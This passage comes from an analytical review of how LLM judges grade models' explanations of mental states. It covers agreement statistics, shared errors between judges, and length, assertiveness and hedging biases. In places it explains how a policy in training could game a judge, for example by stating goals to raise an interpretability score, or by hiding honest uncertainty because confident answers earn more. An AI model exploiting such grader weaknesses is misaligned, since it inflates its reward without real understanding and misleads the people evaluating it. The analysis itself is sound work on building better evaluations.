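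This comparison covers the questions where the human coders were known to have gone wrong, and it leaves out the two coders who had not drifted. The results also varied widely. For one coder, the human and model kappas were 0.58 and 0.93 on the eighth question, but 0.97 and 0.64 on the fifth.

The kappas presumably cover all the re-marked answers, so any mistake that GPT-4o and the coder both made counts as agreement with the lead coder, who stepped in only when they differed. Wang and colleagues say the kappas cover only the answers on which GPT-4o and the coder disagreed, but that cannot be right. With only two possible marks, the lead coder could agree with either GPT-4o or the coder on each of those answers, but not both, so they could not both have kappas above 0.9, as they do on the first question.

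### When similar totals are not agreement

Poglitsch and colleagues' study is the smallest of the five. Four psychologists each marked half of the tasks, which involved social blunders, irony, hints and white lies. GPT-4o marked all of them, with the story and scoring instructions in its prompt. A Mann–Whitney U test found no significant difference between GPT-4o's scores and the experts' (p = 0.75). Poglitsch and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can grade as reliably as clinical psychologists. Their method doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the test only checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than the other.

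The test compares the two sets of marks without matching them answer by answer. Suppose experts reject ten of 100 answers and a judge rejects ten different ones. The test shows no difference because both sets have 90 acceptances and ten rejections. But the judge has accepted every answer the experts rejected, and kappa is about −0.11.

GPT-4o probably did much better than that, but confirming it would require calculating agreement on each answer. The marks were also high overall, so there were few wrong answers that could show whether the judge was lenient. Some questions required only a yes or no, and every story ended with two factual questions that needed no interpretation.

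### Graders of models' answers

Some studies of theory of mind in models don't need a judge. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play rock-paper-scissors and a game between an employee and an inspecting employer. They analysed the models' choices and points and reported no grades for explanations. In one condition the models also had to predict the opponent's next move, but a program can check such a prediction against the actual move.

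In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, people marked the models' Strange Stories answers by hand on the usual scale of 0 to 2. The same study's test of unintentionally offensive remarks showed that hand-marking has limits too. Meta's LLaMA2-70B answered that the speaker did not know the relevant fact, which was always correct, and got full marks in all but one run. The researchers then wrote new versions of the stories, some of which implied that the speaker did know. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish these from versions with no hint either way. Its earlier answers were correct, and careful raters would have agreed on the marks, but the model may simply have tended to attribute ignorance.

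CoMMET directly compares model judges with people on model-written answers. To choose a judge for the benchmark, Chen and colleagues tried Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All three graded 2,582 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, gave to questions answerable from the text alone. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 96.7% to 97.4% of the answers.

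Two human experts then reviewed 89 answers to "why" questions over which the judges had split.

| Judge | Experts agreed | Share of the 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 29% |

These percentages cover only the answers on which the judges disagreed, so they don't measure each judge's overall accuracy. If judges could only mark an answer right or wrong, the pairwise counts imply that they disagreed on 114 of the 2,582 answers and were unanimous on the other 2,468. If every unanimous verdict was correct, even Claude Opus 4.7 would match the experts on at least 96% of all answers, and Gemini on at least 98%. If the experts would have overturned 5% of the unanimous verdicts, Gemini would match them on about 94%.

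Chen and colleagues describe the agreement between Gemini and the experts as high, but they give no agreement figure across all answers. They also do not report whether the judges erred by grading too strictly or too leniently, so readers cannot tell whether Claude Opus 4.7 graded a model from its own family too leniently or too strictly.

Some of the 97% agreement between judges would also be expected by chance. Haiku answered every question correctly in about four out of five stories, which would be consistent with about 93% of its individual answers being right. Two judges that each accepted 93% of answers at random would agree 87% of the time, so 97% agreement would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.8. That is still high, but it leaves more room for error than one might infer from the 97%. At least 89 of the 114 disputes concerned "why" questions, which ask for explanations.

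Chen and colleagues ran a second comparison on 685 answers by GPT-4o to questions that required a picture. The judges agreed with each other slightly less often than in the first comparison, on 94% to 95% of answers. On 53 contested answers, the experts agreed with Gemini 74% of the time, with GPT-5.4 55% and with Claude Opus 4.7 45%. Gemini matched the experts most often in both comparisons, which supports choosing it from these three.

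### From children's answers to models' answers

Success with children's answers doesn't establish that a grader can handle models' answers, because the two kinds of text differ in ways that affect grading. Children's answers in Kovatchev and colleagues' collection average about ten tokens, and Devine and colleagues' graders read at most 35. A grader with that limit would read the correct explanation in answer C of the toy-shop example and the beginning of the shame it invents for the mother, but not the invented fear that Leo will hold it against her.

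Models' wrong answers are also more likely than children's to read like right ones. A child who writes "they have a secret" when asked why the men in the film hide has plainly not explained it. In the cookie story, the father can't see the big cookie. Chen and colleagues told the models that he packs the medium one and asked why. Models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave explanations such as that the big one might be too large for a snack, which is plausible, but nothing in the story suggests it. A grader trained on children's answers may have seen few wrong answers this plausible, and unusual answers already accounted for nearly half of the DistilBERT mistakes that Kovatchev and colleagues' experts reviewed.

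Some of the differences should make models' answers easier to grade. Spelling errors that affected the meaning appeared in 19% of those DistilBERT mistakes, and current models rarely misspell words. Chen and colleagues found that their adult volunteers gave more varied answers than the models did. A judge that compares each answer with a reference might therefore make fewer mistakes on models' answers than on people's.

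Agreement also depends on the proportion of right answers in the test set. The marks in the children's collection are spread almost evenly over 0, 1 and 2, so a grader is tested on plenty of wrong answers. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, a judge that accepts everything still agrees with people 95% of the time. Developers can avoid this by including enough wrong answers in the test set, particularly fluent ones, and reporting the false-positive rate on them. Comparisons between pairs of answers have a fixed baseline, because guessing gives 50% agreement. Social-R1's content model, for example, reached 87.5% agreement with experts on such comparisons.

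Agreement between a model judge and human raters measured before training may not last, because a policy in training is rewarded for satisfying the judge. The people in these studies were not writing to satisfy it.

### When two model judges agree

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* relied on agreement between its two model raters. Such agreement is good evidence only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If two judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of answers, and only about 1% of their shared verdicts will be wrong.

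Two judges can also agree with each other because both wrongly accept the same fluent answers. For example, if people reject 20 of 100 explanations, and both judges accept the same 15 of those 20 along with the 80 that people accept, the judges agree perfectly with each other, with a kappa of 1. But each judge has a false-positive rate of 75% and a kappa with people of only 0.35. Such shared mistakes are plausible because language models learn from overlapping text and often go through similar training.

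Chen and colleagues' figures allow a partial test of majority voting among three judges. The judges split over whether 89 of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were right or wrong. The counts imply that the experts agreed with the majority on 59 of these answers (66%), compared with 82% for Gemini alone. On the contested picture questions, the majority and Gemini each matched the experts 74% of the time.

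Contested answers are harder than average, so the error rate for pairs of judges must be much lower across all answers, unless the unanimous verdicts contain many mistakes. They might, because when Gemini 3.1 Pro had to answer questions like the last one in the toy-shop story, about why Leo is surprised, it misread the child's belief in the same way as many of the models it was chosen to grade. As a judge, it has the reference answer, which rules out this reading and should help. But if all three judges missed the contradiction, their verdict would be unanimous and the experts would never have seen it. Experts could check for such mistakes with little work by reviewing a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If they reviewed 300 and found no mistakes, the error rate among the rest would very probably be below about 1%.

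## Why do judges accept explanations that the evidence does not support?

A judge without a reference answer can't reject an explanation for differing from the reference. It must rely on the evidence, which often fits several explanations. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), which tests whether the model's inferences about minds agree with its predictions of behaviour, notes that many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same action.

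A bystander in the toy shop, for instance, couldn't be certain whether Leo's mother had missed his shout, had heard it and was teasing him, or wanted to teach him patience. Bayes' rule, which *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* uses as one of its standards, gives the probability of a mental state m after an action a. In its simplest form it is

P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) × P(m)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(a | m) is how likely the action would be if the agent were in that state, and P(m) is how likely the state was before the action. The numbers in this table are invented.

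| Mental state | P(a given m) | P(m) | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the shout, thinks he wants the car | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 93% |
| Heard it, and is teasing him | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 6% |
| Wants to teach him patience | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | Under 1% |

The best and worst of these explanations differ by a factor of 2.5 in how well they account for what the mother did, and by a factor of 60 in how likely they were beforehand. A judge that checks only whether a motive would explain the act ignores the larger difference. To take it into account, the judge has to estimate those prior likelihoods itself, because the scene doesn't show how often mothers tease their sons or teach them lessons in toy shops.

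### When behaviour could settle the question

An observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only under strong assumptions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list four in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*: the situation is fully observable, the agent always acts in the best way for its goal, it pursues that goal equally well in new settings, and the observer can create those settings and watch the agent in them.

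The toy-shop story meets none of these conditions. It leaves out most of what the mother knows and has said to Leo before. She doesn't choose the best action for her goal, since she could have checked with him before paying. She appears in only one scene, and a judge can't observe what she would buy in a quiet shop.

One of Arghal and colleagues' experiments shows why being able to change the setting matters. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run, which fits both an agent that wants the key and one that wants to get past the door. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it had mostly been fetching the key to open the door. But when two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the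 key in 67% of runs. Someone who had seen only those runs could easily have concluded that it wanted the key.

Failures are also hard to interpret. The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, and an observer might mistake its inability to find the way for a lack of interest in the goal.

Transcripts of real conversations contain more behaviour than a short story, but they leave out what the speakers saw. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) uses recordings in which one person searches a building while another directs the search over an audio link. Some of the searcher's beliefs came from things that neither person mentioned, so nobody could have inferred those beliefs from the transcript.

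### Entailed or merely permitted

Few attributions are certain, so a judge needs a definition of support that doesn't require certainty. In natural language inference, a standard task in language processing, a model decides whether a set of premises entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, extend the task to intentions and call the result attributional natural language inference. A model first picks the intention behind what an agent did, then draws a conclusion from that intention and the original premises.

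Quan and colleagues' formal definition requires the premises to entail the intention, so the intention must be present if the premises are true. Elsewhere they describe the same step more loosely, as finding the most probable intention. In one of their examples, the head of a company that is about to be taken over cancels the closing meeting and announces that the firm is considering all its options. The press reports talks with another bidder, and the company's lawyers ask for more time. Quan and colleagues conclude that the company wants to start a bidding war. That may well be the most probable intention, but the premises don't entail it, because the company could also be delaying to check the details of the deal.

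The same test distinguishes answer A from answer B in the toy-shop question. According to answer A, the mother did not hear Leo and still thinks he wants the car. The narrator states the first part. The second part follows if she remembers what Leo told her a few minutes earlier and means what she says. The cars were sold out and the robots weren't, so she can only be apologising for the car.

According to answer B, she wants to teach the child patience. This is consistent with the story but doesn't follow from it, and buying a present on the spot would be an odd way to teach a child to wait. It would follow only if we added the premise that she wants to teach him patience, which is already B's claim.

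The premises that must be added to the evidence to reach an attribution are a practical guide to how well it is supported. A needs only ordinary premises, such as that people remember what they have just heard. A judge that required the evidence alone to entail an attribution would reject almost all of them, including A, while one that accepted whatever the evidence permits would accept B.

Quan and colleagues tested their method in a word game and did not test judges. Five of the six players get the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, gets a related one, such as "apple". Nobody is told who the spy is. The players describe their words without lying and then vote on whom to eliminate. As the spy, models won 9.58% of their games when they did not infer the players' roles before acting, 13.75% when they did, and 17.08% when they also used a theorem prover, a program that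 checks logical steps. The only "intentions" to infer were the two roles, so the game is much easier than a story in which a mother could have any number of motives.

### Judging coherence instead of support

One reason a judge might accept B is that it is coherent, and a judge can check coherence without looking at the evidence. Guilt, a disappointed child and a lesson in patience fit together well, but they would fit together just as well in a story about a different mother.

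Some rubrics measure this kind of coherence. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, an assistant that talks to a user and keeps a list of the user's probable goals. It shops for groceries, moves objects in a simulated home or writes code. A model judge gives it an interpretability score from 0 to 10 for how clearly its actions follow from the listed goals. The judge's prompt also includes the question of "whether incorrect actions can be explained by the goal beliefs".

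Suppose the user wants a light lemon cake, but the assistant lists "wants a rich chocolate cake" and buys cocoa. Both the goal and the purchase are wrong, but this criterion counts in the assistant's favour because the purchase follows from the goal. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out why the assistant went wrong, but it would be far too lenient as a test of whether the assistant had understood the user. Ma and colleagues separately score whether the conversation justifies each change to the list, which should reveal the mistake.

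This example shows what a rubric can reward. There is only indirect evidence on whether judges prefer coherent explanations when nobody asks them to. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found that models wrote coherent-looking accounts of people's beliefs that had no basis in what happened, but they did not test whether coherence made a judge more likely to accept an account. A direct test would compare explanations that are equally well supported but differ in coherence.

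### Filling gaps with a guess

A judge may also work out its own explanation and accept answers that match it. If the evidence is thin, that explanation depends heavily on what the judge already expected. A judge that expects parents in stories to teach lessons could accept B for that reason.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, measured how well models use evidence about goals. They gave each model a planning problem, such as stacking lettered blocks or delivering packages by truck, and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. They then showed the model some or all of an agent's actions and asked it to name the most likely goal, or more than one if several tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. For comparison, they ran a conventional program that counts how many of each goal's required steps the agent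 has already taken.

| | Correct, 10% of actions shown | Correct, all actions shown | Goals named, 10% shown | Goals named, all shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Conventional program | 45% | 99% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

When every action was shown, the program identified the true goal 99% of the time, which indicates that the evidence was almost always sufficient. GPT-4o still missed the goal more than half the time. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior expectations and failed to take the evidence into account.

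That conclusion is slightly overstated. GPT-4o kept the same accuracy while naming fewer than half as many goals, so the extra actions did help it narrow the list. Prior knowledge also gives little reason to expect one tower of lettered blocks over another, so GPT-4o may have lost track of where the blocks were. Either weakness would be a problem in a judge, but these models were inferring goals themselves, and these results don't show that they would grade other models' explanations equally badly.

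GPT-4o once justified its choice by stating that no goal on the list mentioned a particular block, when several did. The required format put the scores before the reasons, so the model had already committed to an answer when it wrote the reasons. Many judges also give reasons with their grades, and these may be an equally unreliable record of what the judge checked.

GPT-5.4 made a different mistake in one problem where it saw 30% of the actions. It correctly narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, but then committed to a wrong one. A judge that did this with the toy-shop story would accept an unfounded explanation that matched its guess and reject a well-supported one that didn't.

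A judge's guess can only be as good as the alternatives it considers. Ma and colleagues tested part of GOOD on 30 multiple-choice questions. A model that compared candidate answers in pairs always ranked the correct one first if it was on the list, but when a model had to write the candidates itself, the top one was correct only a third of the time. This was a small test of general question answering, but a judge without a reference is in much the same position as a model that has to write its own candidates.

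### Making the same mistake as the policy

The judge's guess could also contain the same mistake as the policy's answer. In CoMMET, Gemini 3.1 Pro shared a misreading with many of the models it was chosen to grade. Without a reference answer to rule out such a mistake, the judge would treat it as correct.

A judge may accept a wrong explanation if it misreads the story in the same way as the policy. How often this happens depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each misreads 20% of stories. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge will misread about 20% of the stories that the policy got wrong, and not always in the same way. If the same stories mislead both, the judge could misread all of them and accept all the policy's wrong answers.

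Gusmão and colleagues found that all of their models were overconfident when they had seen few actions and tended to overlook goals in the middle of the list. Shared weaknesses make shared mistakes more likely, but the researchers don't report how often two models chose the same wrong goal. The large differences in accuracy are more encouraging, because a model that is right 97% of the time should be able to catch many of the mistakes of one that is right 45% of the time, at least when the evidence is complete.

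### Giving credit for any stated motive

A judge that follows its rubric perfectly can still be lenient if the rubric gives credit for stating a motive without requiring the motive to be correct.

Ma and colleagues' interpretability score comes close to this. They compared GOOD with two baseline assistants that didn't write down any goals, one that used the whole conversation and one that used a summary. The judge's prompt states that "the absence of explicit reasoning is itself a failure of interpretability", and the baselines scored far lower than GOOD. Ma and colleagues say this gap is "expected by design", because a judge can't verify goals that an assistant doesn't reveal.

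The score is therefore not evidence that GOOD understood its users better. It is a fair measure of whether a developer can follow what the assistant is doing, which is how the paper presents it. But if a developer used a similar score as a training reward, a policy could raise its reward a lot just by stating goals. A simple control is to replace GOOD's list of goals with one written for a different user. If the score barely fell, the judge would be giving credit for stating goals, not for getting them right.

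The toy-shop criterion "Explains the apology by the mother's state of mind", which answer B would meet, has the same weakness. Kovatchev and colleagues' scheme avoids it by giving no credit for inappropriate mind-reading.

### How often do judges make this mistake?

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz did not measure how often a judge accepts fluent explanations that are known to be wrong, and neither did Ma and colleagues. The closest figure for explanations of mental states is an estimate that a small Llama model accepted roughly half or more of the wrong answers to one of Wang and colleagues' questions. People wrote those answers, which varied in quality, so the estimate is not a rate for fluent answers written by a model.

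Kowalyshyn and Scheutz did have judges look for unfounded attributions. They used six of the search conversations, which contained 1,142 utterances. Three models and a pair of people read the transcripts and, after every utterance, noted what each speaker believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Another pair of annotations, made by people who could also watch the video, served as the reference. A model judge then compared each set of notes with the reference and flagged the differences.

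One type of difference was an "unsupported belief", which the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. This is close to an unfounded attribution. People checked the judge's flags of every type for the first conversation, and the last column of the table gives the share they found correct.

| Who wrote the notes | Judge | Unsupported beliefs flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
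| Two people | Claude Sonnet 4 | 233 | 52% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 446 | 79% |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 645 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,510 | 73% |

The first and last rows are the easiest to compare because the same judge graded both. It flagged more than six times as many unsupported beliefs in Claude's notes as in the people's. Part of that difference may come from the length of the notes, since longer notes contain more material that the reference might not include.

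Three of the four judges graded notes written by the same model as themselves, and they still flagged hundreds of beliefs as unsupported. A model can therefore find fault with its own kind of output, at least when it has a reference. The check covered only the flagged beliefs and found many false alarms, which are a form of strictness. Nobody counted the unsupported beliefs that the judges missed, so the check does not show how lenient they were.

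Ma and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and people recruited online use the same rubrics to grade shopping baskets, actions and conversations, though not explanations. The model's average score was higher than the people's in nine of twelve comparisons. For the grocery baskets, it gave the three assistants 76%, 82% and 84%, while people gave them 65%, 75% and 77%.

Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between these two sets of scores and treat the judge as a reasonable stand-in for people. The figure matches a correlation calculated from only the three pairs of averages. It also can't detect leniency, because adding ten points to every score the judge gave would leave it unchanged. But the judge scored one baseline in the simulated home lower than people did, giving it 29% where they gave 44%.

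### Leniency or reasonable disagreement?

People also accept plausible motives, so it may be unfair to call a judge lenient for doing the same. In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's study, the two people who worked from transcripts agreed on every note after discussion, but the judge still flagged 233 unsupported beliefs in their work. On some of Wang and colleagues' questions, most participants gave a wrong explanation, and many would probably have accepted one from a model.

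Some attributions that seem unfounded may also be sensible. As an example of an unsupported belief, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe a note that the searcher's goal is to follow the director's instructions, at a point where the reference records no new goal. Most readers would probably accept that note, because the whole task consists of following the director's instructions.

Other results suggest that strong judges are often right, or too strict. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), people checked GPT-5-mini's reasoning when it graded social conversations and found it valid 93.3% of the time. They agreed with one another 90.7% of the time. If that is simple agreement between pairs of raters who each accepted about 93% of the reasoning, they would agree about 87.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.26. The raters therefore agreed that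 most of the reasoning was valid, but not very well on which parts weren't. They may also have been lenient, because the justifications they read were fluent.

Comparing a judge with several independent raters would help separate leniency from disagreement. Suppose five trained raters grade a set of explanations. All five reject 60, and three of the five reject another 40. Two judges each accept 20 of these 100, so both have a false-positive rate of 20% against the majority.

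| | Accepts, of the 60 that all raters reject | Accepts, of the 40 that split the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Judge 2 | 12 | 8 |

Judge 1 mostly agrees with a minority of careful raters. Judge 2 accepts a fifth of the explanations that none of the five raters accept, which is hard to explain except as leniency. Measuring how often a judge rejects explanations that all five raters accept would show whether it is too strict.

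Different raters can miss the same errors, so cases where the truth is known, such as Wang and colleagues' true stories, would also help. Researchers could then count how often both readers and judges accept a fluent explanation that the story's author has ruled out.

They could also change the evidence and keep the explanation the same. If the toy-shop story no longer stated that the mother missed the shout, answer A should lose some of its support. If the story began with her telling a friend that Leo must learn to wait, answer B should gain some. People may reasonably disagree about how much the marks should change, but a judge whose marks don't change at all isn't grading the explanation against the story.

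## Do longer and more confident explanations get higher grades?

A longer explanation can deserve a higher grade. "Because the cars were sold out" would get at most 1 point as an explanation of the mother's apology, but adding "and she still thinks he wants one" would raise the grade to 2. A judge has a length bias, also called verbosity bias, if it also gives a higher grade to "because the cars were sold out, so there were none left to buy", which is longer but explains nothing more.

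Confident wording can also deserve credit, since hedging is misleading when the story leaves no doubt about the agent's mental state. A judge has a confidence bias if it gives higher grades to confident wording regardless of the strength of the evidence.

### Rewriting one answer

Researchers can measure both biases by rewriting one answer in several ways without changing its claims, then comparing the grades. Here is answer A from the toy-shop example with three such rewrites.

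| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| A | "She did not hear Leo ask for the robot, so she still thinks he wants the red car, and the cars were sold out." |
| Padded | "She did not hear Leo ask for the robot, so his request never reached her. She still thinks he wants the red car, just as she did before, and the cars were sold out, with none left." |
| Assertive | "She clearly did not hear Leo ask for the robot, so she undoubtedly still thinks he wants the red car, and the cars were sold out." |
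| Hedged | "She did not hear Leo ask for the robot, so she probably still thinks he wants the red car, and the cars were sold out." |

An unbiased judge would give all four the same mark. "Probably" is a fair word here, because the story never states what she believes.

Answers C and D are less suitable for this test because each differs from A in more than one way. C is longer and also claims that the mother is ashamed and afraid, so a judge that preferred it might be rewarding the length or the invented feelings. Only a comparison with a padded answer as long as C would show which. D is less certain than A because it contains the word "probably", but it is also longer because it has an extra sentence about the evidence.

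The test also needs answers that deserve less than full marks. Padding can't raise answer A's grade, which is already the full 2 points, but it could raise the grade of an answer that deserves 1. Judges also sometimes grade the same text differently the second time, so researchers should subtract the rate of those changes from the rate of changes after a rewrite.

### Padding

The controlled experiments below used maths, science, factual questions, job interviews and general requests. None involved grading explanations of mental states, so applying their results to the toy shop is an extrapolation.

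Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested some of the newest judges on 500 maths and science questions. Each question had two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one answer with redundant phrases. Each judge then had to pick the better answer and was told to ignore length.

All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, favored the clearer answer less often when it was padded. Lukassen and colleagues counted this as a bias only if padding clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed when they resent the same prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, rewarded padding.

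Some of those changed verdicts may have been reasonable. One padded answer begins, "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book." The better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and such padding makes an answer less clear. The experiment still shows why researchers should pad each answer in turn. If they pad only the worse one, a judge that penalizes padding will look accurate.

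Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested slightly older models on 50 pairs of answers, where one answer was an expanded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. The right verdict was always a tie. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
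| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score comes from a difference of only six pairs, so its preference for shorter answers could be due to chance. The positive scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance.

Soumik also compared 25 complete answers with versions cut short, and each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude and GPT-4o reward completeness, since they did not favor length in the other test. It is little evidence about Llama and Gemini, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every pair right.

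### Small judges and reward models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges, including smaller models that developers often use in training. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. To test for length bias, they shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one. They did the same with assertive wording and with concrete details such as numbers and technical terms. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

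| Judge | Length | Assertiveness | Concrete details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained as a judge | 51.2% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B, a reward model | 12.5% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM, a reward model | 38.2% | 20.7% | 18.9% |

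The last column is the most relevant to answer C, because C's invented feelings are also added detail. If the column's results carry over, C would rarely mislead a strong general model but might often mislead a small model trained as a judge. But judges may catch a false number in a factual answer more easily than a plausible invented feeling.

The lowest figures probably overstate the bias. Across all twelve kinds of bias in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, which suggests that many were close enough for any rewrite to change them. The counts for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 1,087 and 118, so its changes were mostly in the direction of the bias.

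However, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked its two answers as people had ranked the originals. This removed pairs in which the rewrite had changed which answer was better, but it also removed pairs that Gemini misjudged because of the rewrite, and other judges might have misjudged those too.

Reward models differ in the direction of their length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five of them preferred a correct solution to a school maths problem over an incorrect one. DeBERTa, the oldest type of model in the test, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise, which is no better than guessing. The other four did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and AllenAI's Llama-based model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

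A developer can't assume that a judge prefers longer answers. A length limit such as Social-R1's gate would help if the judge rewards padding, but if the judge already penalizes padding, the limit could further encourage answers that leave things out.

### Hedged and assertive wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compares judges with people most directly. The researchers took answers to factual questions and added a phrase expressing either certainty, such as "I am confident that", or uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges had reference answers, so they only needed to check whether the facts matched. The table shows how often they accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

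| Judge | No phrase | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

When correct answers sounded unsure, GPT-4o rejected about one in five of those it would otherwise have accepted. GPT-4 Turbo did not show this bias. Phrases of certainty did not lead any judge to accept more answers, and some judges accepted slightly fewer answers that contained them.

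Human graders did not show this penalty for hedged answers. Three groups of three people each graded 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for answers with no added phrase, 87.3% for answers with a phrase expressing certainty and 87.0% for answers with one expressing uncertainty. The reported figures imply that GPT-4o's overall accuracy, across right and wrong answers, fell by about ten points when the answers were hedged. The human sample was small, but it would probably have shown a drop that large.

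These judges are now old, and "I'm not sure" is a stronger hedge than the "probably" in answer D. Zhou and colleagues report newer figures, but in their assertiveness test they made the better answer more hesitant and the worse one more assertive at the same time, so the test can't separate a penalty for hedging from a reward for assertiveness.

Hedging also lowered grades when judges scored one answer at a time. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had GPT-4o add phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" to job-interview answers, and checked by hand that the content stayed the same. Seven models then graded both versions on a five-point rubric. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, and every model scored the confident ones higher. The hedged average is about 20% lower. The paper's figure of 25.6% is roughly how much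 higher the confident average is.

An interviewer may reasonably want a candidate to sound confident, so part of this gap could reflect the task. But the judges' reasons suggest that hedging also affected how they assessed the content. In a sample of 66 hedged and 66 confident interviews, they cited missing detail in 60 of the hedged ones and 53 of the confident ones, although the answers contained the same details.

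The judge's instructions also affect how much it favours assertive answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and compared three judging prompts. With the standard prompt, this shifted verdict probabilities by 4 to 11 percentage points towards the more assertive answer. The shift was at most 2 points with one of the other prompts and 8 to 14 points with the third.

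### Why honest uncertainty can lose

A model that knows the answer to a factual question can often avoid hedging, but even an ideal reader may have to hedge about mental states, because the evidence can support more than one intention.

Suppose a bystander's evidence makes it 60% likely that Leo's mother missed his shout and 40% likely that she heard it and is teasing him. A judge gives 1 point for naming the true intention, 0 for naming the false one and 0.5 for any answer that hedges. A policy that always asserts the likelier intention earns 0.6 on average, while one that always hedges earns 0.5. Training with this judge would therefore reward a policy for hiding its uncertainty.

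Changing the credit for hedging doesn't solve this. With two possible intentions, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so a hedge that earns half marks never scores better on average than naming that intention. If a hedge earned 0.7, hedging would score better in this case, but the policy could also earn 0.7 on every question by saying that either intention is possible, without reading the story.

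The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, avoids the problem by grading stated probabilities. It is a loss, so lower is better:

Brier loss = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the answer gives to intention i, and oᵢ is 1 if that intention is the true one and 0 otherwise. If the answer gives two intentions probabilities of 60% and 40%, the loss is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 when the likelier intention is true and 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 when it is false. If the likelier intention is true 60% of the time, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. An answer that gives the likelier intention a probability of 100% has a loss of 0 when that intention is true and 2 when it is false, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80.

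| Answer | Average grade from the judge | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the likelier intention | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judge gives higher grades to answers stated with certainty, whereas an explainer gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. Unlike the judge, the Brier score also distinguishes an accurate 60/40 estimate from a vague "could be either".

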